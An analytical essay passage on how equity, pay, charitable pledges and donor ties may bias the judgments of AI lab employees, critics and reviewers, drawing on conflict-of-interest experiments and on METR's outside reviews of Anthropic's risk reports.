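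Such agreements are poor evidence that pay changes beliefs, since a company has little reason to pay for the silence of people who agree with it. But the agreements could have distorted other people's beliefs. An applicant who asks former employees about a lab will hear mostly from satisfied ones if the rest have signed, and she may honestly conclude that people who leave have few complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement. He was ready to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, as Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that June. After he refused, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned equity. Kokotajlo could not have counted on that, so his choice is good evidence that the money did not control what he said.

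Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, in a post warning that AI could kill everyone. Employees keep no shares until they have worked there for six months, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A general slowdown in AI would probably lower its value, while trouble at Anthropic alone might raise it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November he spoke at a protest for slower AI development outside Anthropic's headquarters. His call for a slowdown therefore goes against his financial interest, though his criticism of Anthropic may not.

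Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it do so later. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He was describing motivated reasoning among his colleagues, whom he was well placed to observe, though only for four months.

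Resignations can't show how many of those who stayed were biased. Suppose 200 people join a lab because they fear AI, and ten later resign in protest. The other 190 may have judged carefully that they could do more good by staying, or half of them may have talked themselves into believing that. An outsider would see ten resignations in both cases.

Even a wave of resignations just after a vesting date would not settle whether money distorts employees' judgment. It would suggest that the people who left had already decided to go and were waiting for their money. Employees whose beliefs had changed would still be working there.

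### Critics and advisers have incentives too

Critics of the labs can also have money and standing at stake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It has paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000. If they announced that the danger was small, donors might stop giving.

Defenders of Soares and Yudkowsky reply that both could earn well elsewhere. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft. Yudkowsky says that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he has already changed MIRI's public mission sharply twice. Their salaries are also small compared with the holdings of many Anthropic employees, and don't grow with a company's value. So the financial incentive seems weaker on MIRI's side. The incentive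 to protect a reputation may be just as strong, because someone who has warned of disaster for twenty years would find it very hard to admit being wrong.

A founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, defended himself in much the same way as Thomas. He said he had argued publicly against fears of AI since at least 2023, before he had a company to profit from, and that people's social groups influence them more than money does. His record makes it less likely that he formed his opinion because of the company, but it can't show that he has examined new evidence fairly since he founded it.

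Some critics of the labs also have a stake in how much people trust them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Guidelight would matter less if the public trusted companies to set their own standards, which is a reason to ask Adler for evidence, as one would ask a lab employee who owns shares.

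Outsiders can also have reasons to go easy on a lab. Many Anthropic employees sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People in the movement have guessed that equity held by sympathisers could be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. A nonprofit that hopes for some of this money may hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if nobody at the nonprofit owns shares.

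Career advisers are not neutral either. 80,000 Hours has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has invested in Anthropic. 80,000 Hours has also recommended some lab jobs for years, so its staff would find it painful to conclude that those jobs did harm. A disclosure such as Wiblin's about his chip shares helps listeners decide how closely to check his argument, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

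### How much is a biased opinion worth?

Suppose a woman is considering a job at a frontier lab, and before she hears the case for joining, she thinks it is as likely to be right as wrong. She has a 90% chance of finding the case convincing if it is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. In 200 such decisions, half of them with a right case, she would be convinced correctly 90 times and mistakenly 30 times. So when she is convinced, the chance that the case is right is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

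Now suppose that she wants the job, and this raises her chance of accepting a bad case from 30% to 70%. She would be convinced correctly 90 times and mistakenly 70 times, so the chance that she is right when convinced falls to 90 out of 160, or about 56%. Her agreement is still evidence for taking the job, but it is right only slightly more often than a coin toss would be. Her bias does not make the case for joining less likely to be right than it was before she heard it.

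Her colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten people with this degree of bias were all convinced independently, the chance that the case was right would rise above 90%. But people at one lab hear the same arguments, own the same stock and eat lunch together. If they would all make the same mistake, agreement among ten of them is no stronger evidence than one person's judgment.

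Bias can also make an insider's doubts more informative. Suppose wanting the job makes her more likely to accept any case for taking it, so that she accepts 97% of good cases and 70% of bad ones. If she still turns the job down, the chance that the case was good is 3 in 33, or about 9%. For the unbiased woman it would be 10 in 80, or 12.5%. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who concludes, against her own interest, that a lab is doing good.

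## Which safeguards against self-deception have been proposed, and would they work?

An applicant can protect herself a little by writing down what she thinks of the company, and what would make her leave, before she hears what it would pay her. The idea follows from experiments such as those in *Bribing the Self*, in which advisers gave less biased advice if they judged the options before learning about their bonus.

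Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested whether people would choose this protection for themselves. More than 9,000 participants recommended one of two gambles to a client. Gamble A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Gamble B's chance of paying $2 was either 80% or 40%, each equally likely, and the adviser saw the result of one random draw from B. If the draw paid nothing, the chance that B was the 40% version rose to 75%, which left B with a 50% chance of paying out. A was then better for the client, so an adviser who earned a 15-cent commission for recommending B had a conflict of interest.

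When the experimenters set the order, 79% of conflicted advisers who learned about the commission first recommended the gamble that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first. Seeing both at once was about as bad as seeing the commission first. Seeing the clue first therefore helped, but most advisers who did so still recommended the gamble that paid them.

Other advisers could choose whether to see the clue or the commission first. 30% paid to see the clue first when that cost a third of the commission, and 41% paid to see the commission first when that cost the same amount. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want the commission first, so a voluntary safeguard will miss many of the people who most need it.

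Seeing the clue before the commission does help advisers who want that order. The experimenters overrode some choices at random. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had asked for the clue first recommended the gamble that paid them a commission about 20 percentage points less often than those who had asked for the commission first. There was no such gap among advisers whose choices were overridden, so wanting to be impartial seems to have done little without the procedure. Raising the stakes a hundredfold didn't significantly change the effect of the order, but the commission was still only about $15.

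A lab applicant can't fully copy the experiment, because she already knows that labs pay well. Her notes may be more useful later, as a check on value drift. However, she may learn something that justifies a change of mind, which is why Carlsmith wouldn't promise to keep his views. She can partly avoid this problem by writing down events that would make her leave, instead of opinions. If an Anthropic employee had written that she would leave if the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, then when it did so in February 2026, she would have had to quit or explain why the commitments no longer mattered. Her explanation might be good, but she could check it with a friend who had read the original note.

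Carlsmith published a condition of this kind. If the job keeps him from doing roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He has plenty of room to decide whether this condition has been met, but readers can at least see whether he still publishes.

### Second opinions and disclosure

80,000 Hours advises people to discuss a lab job with others before accepting it. It warns that most employees will speak honestly about the good their company does, but that the company selected them for believing in it. It also tells applicants to trust a company's sacrifices more than its statements. But it can be hard to tell how much a company has sacrificed. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but its Claude app then reached the top of the American app charts, and Axios notes that the refusal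 may not have reduced revenue overall.

A second opinion from someone with no stake helps less than one might hope. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews experiments in which people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one. But this worked only if they heard both at the same time, knew which one had the conflict, and received advice that was clearly slanted. A simpler remedy was to give people a cooling-off period or let them decide in private, which made them follow bad advice less often. So an applicant would do well to ask for a week to decide, and to talk to one of the lab's critics during it.

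Disclosure is supposed to protect the audience. When Carlsmith or Thomas writes that he has a financial interest in Anthropic, readers can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave the audience worse off. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, and earned less than guessers who knew nothing of the conflict. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or because it seems more acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned.

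Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment in the same review, advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they would gain from it. When advisers disclosed this conflict of interest, 81% of recipients followed the advice, compared with 52% of those who didn't know about it. Recipients who were told trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. An applicant might feel similar pressure when a friendly recruiter mentions his shares in the lab.

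Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to tell others how many dots a grid contained. Advisers who couldn't avoid the conflict overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose the conflict and 29 when they didn't. In a second experiment, advisers could turn down the conflicted pay, and 63% accepted it when they didn't have to disclose it, compared with 33% when they did.

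This suggests that a lab could make disclosure more useful by offering safety staff the same total pay in cash and having them state publicly whether they took the cash or the shares. Without that option, an employee can avoid the conflict only by giving up a large part of her pay, and her disclosure mainly reaches readers who don't know how to use it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, point out that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying. A lab employee is probably sincere, so readers can't easily tell how far to discount her opinion.

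### Cash instead of shares

Adam Scholl proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash. He worried that nearly everyone responsible for warning about a dangerous model would lose a great deal of money by doing so. He argued that because the evidence about AI risk is so ambiguous, even honorable people could rationalize staying quiet.

One commenter replied that companies might want evaluators to own shares, because a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money, and because colleagues may listen more readily to someone who seems to be one of them. Scholl disagreed. He thought an evaluator should estimate the risk and the company should act on the estimate, ideally under rules it had set beforehand, regardless of what the warning cost her. The commenter agreed with this ideal but didn't expect companies to live up to it, and on balance still favored paying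 evaluators in cash.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggested that whether a stake in the company makes an employee more persuasive depends on the audience. Colleagues know that a delay would hurt the share price, so an employee who would also lose money may persuade them. The public often can't tell what is good for the company, and many people think labs talk about extinction as marketing, so an employee addressing the public is better off with no stake. Jacob Coxon had the advantage of having visibly given up his Anthropic shares by resigning.

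The argument from credibility also applies only to warnings that people actually give. If owning shares halves the chance that an evaluator speaks up, her warning has to be twice as persuasive to make up for it. Nobody has measured either effect at a lab.

Another objection was the cost of replacing equity with cash. A commenter estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At the top of that range the equity is worth $600,000, so replacing it for 1,000 people would cost $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. If 50 of the 1,000 do, replacing their equity would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed, according to Fore, so it could afford even the larger sum.

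Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Scholl's examples included company leaders, safety staff and the people who test models for dangerous behavior. A company could easily pay its testers in cash, but the founders who read their findings each held shares worth billions. One commenter would have preferred that all technical and policy staff hold no ordinary equity, and suggested "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide when it had been achieved, and employees might wait decades for the money.

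Carlsmith accepted his equity for now, although he thinks refusing it would remove much of the conflict of interest. His reasons include donations, security, his family, and the freedom to choose his next job and fund his own projects, and he acknowledged that some of these aren't altruistic. He recognizes that he has a conflict even before any shares vest, because he will receive them if he stays. He will reconsider if his influence at the company grows.

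He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If safety researchers have to give up their shares without cash in return, they take a large pay cut that capabilities researchers don't, and people who care about both safety and money may choose capabilities work. This is a good argument against pressing individuals to refuse equity, but not against Scholl's proposal, as long as the cash is worth as much as the shares.

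### Selling shares and giving them away

Anthropic's 2026 listing let employees reduce their stakes. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company reported its 2026 results. An employee with the median holding of about $10 million could sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million later, if the price held. A 20% fall in the share price would then cost her $1.1 million instead of $2 million, but her remaining stake would still be worth several years' salary.

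Few employees may want to sell that much. Before the listing, buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A commenter on Carlsmith's post believed that many people who had sold shares in earlier rounds used the money to exercise more options, partly because this could greatly increase their later donations. If so, they may have ended up with a larger stake.

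Pledging shares to charity is meant to counter greed. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the listing price. Thomas's pledge is legally binding. The Giving What We Can pledge, in which people promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities, is not, which makes it easier to break.

An employee who keeps a pledge to donate equity still has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and company matching strengthens that reason. According to a comment on Carlsmith's post, Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

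Suppose an early employee pledges half of her $10 million in shares to charity, and the company matches the pledge three to one. Her charities are due $20 million, and she keeps $5 million. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a 20% drop costs her $1 million and her charities $4 million. Without the pledge, it would have cost her $2 million and the charities nothing. If she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, the pledge more than doubles what she stands to lose when caution lowers the share price. This isn't a reason to give less, but it makes the pledge a poor safeguard against self-deception.

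Donations from lab staff can compromise the people who are supposed to check the labs. Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic staff could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's policy recommends reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but that may not rule out reviewers who hope for a donation.

METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. Several other safety nonprofits, including MIRI, had published no policy on gifts from lab employees. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

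Some people in effective altruism have suggested that charities publish what share of their money comes from AI insiders, and cap that share. A cap would help more than publication, because people use disclosures badly. But a cap would force a charity to turn down money just when it could grow fastest, so the charities that could gain the most from lab wealth have the least reason to adopt one.

### Once in the job

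80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. Researchers may also be able to spend some of their working time with a safety group elsewhere. Both measures address social pressure, which Thomas thought distorted his judgment far more than his shares did. But many friends in AI safety don't offer an outside view, because they know the same people and may hope for the same donations. A person who thinks the lab should close would test an employee's reasoning better, if the two can stay friends.

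The same guide advises employees to notice when their role changes. It mentions reports of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. An employee who would have turned down a capabilities job may accept it in stages, as a safety project becomes a product feature and then a product. She would be more likely to notice this if she kept a written description of the work she agreed to do and reread it every few months.

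It also tells employees to stay able to quit, both financially and psychologically. An engineer who lives on what a nonprofit would pay her can leave without moving house. Savings make leaving easier, while unvested shares make it harder. The listing may therefore have freed some long-serving employees to act on their doubts. Psychological readiness is harder to arrange, because savings don't replace colleagues or an interesting job.

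None of this advice has the experimental support that the order of information has. 80,000 Hours based its guide partly on surveys of people it considers experts, some of whom warned that colleagues could change a newcomer's mind for bad reasons.

Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic requires him to get approval only for writing about his work there. This protects his freedom to speak more than it protects his beliefs from bias. He keeps the communications team informally updated about his other writing on AI, and he expects confidentiality and a busy job to limit what he writes as well. The approval rule also covers the subject on which he will have the most inside knowledge. Still, if he keeps writing about AI risk, readers can compare his new opinions with the ones he published before he was hired.

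Few applicants could get such terms. Carlsmith was a well-known writer with bargaining power, and Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't negotiate even over pay. A lab could offer the same freedom to all of its safety staff, which would also spare them from asking for it while trying to impress an interviewer.

### What the company can check

Anthropic tries to find out whether applicants care more about money than about safety. According to Axios, every candidate has a culture interview, which can include a question about the company's stock falling to zero. Anthropic suggests the questions but doesn't fully script them, and some applicants remembered a more general one about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the stock question was not always part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest interviewers were using it in 2025.

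A candidate's answer shows little if they know what the interviewer wants to hear. Suppose half of the candidates would really accept their stock going to zero. If 95% of them give the approved answer, and 80% of the others have learned to give it too, then that answer raises the chance that a candidate means it from 50% to only about 54%. One Blind user admitted in an interview that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A company that rejects such people may lose some of its most candid applicants. Even a sincere candidate is only predicting how they will feel years later, with millions of dollars at stake.

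Outside review doesn't depend on anyone's self-knowledge. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an outside reviewer, also read a private version and other confidential data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

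Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The review shows that an outsider with access to private data can spot doubts that a public summary leaves out. It doesn't show that money distorted anyone's judgment. The public wording was literally true of the central estimate, and its writers may have been cautious about an uncertain number or about what they revealed to competitors. It's also unclear which answer would have made the company more money. Crossing a safety threshold can bring costly obligations, but a company about to sell shares might want investors to know how fast its research was moving.

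In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

The company still controls much of what the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement if METR has less to gain from the answer, so its rules on donations matter.
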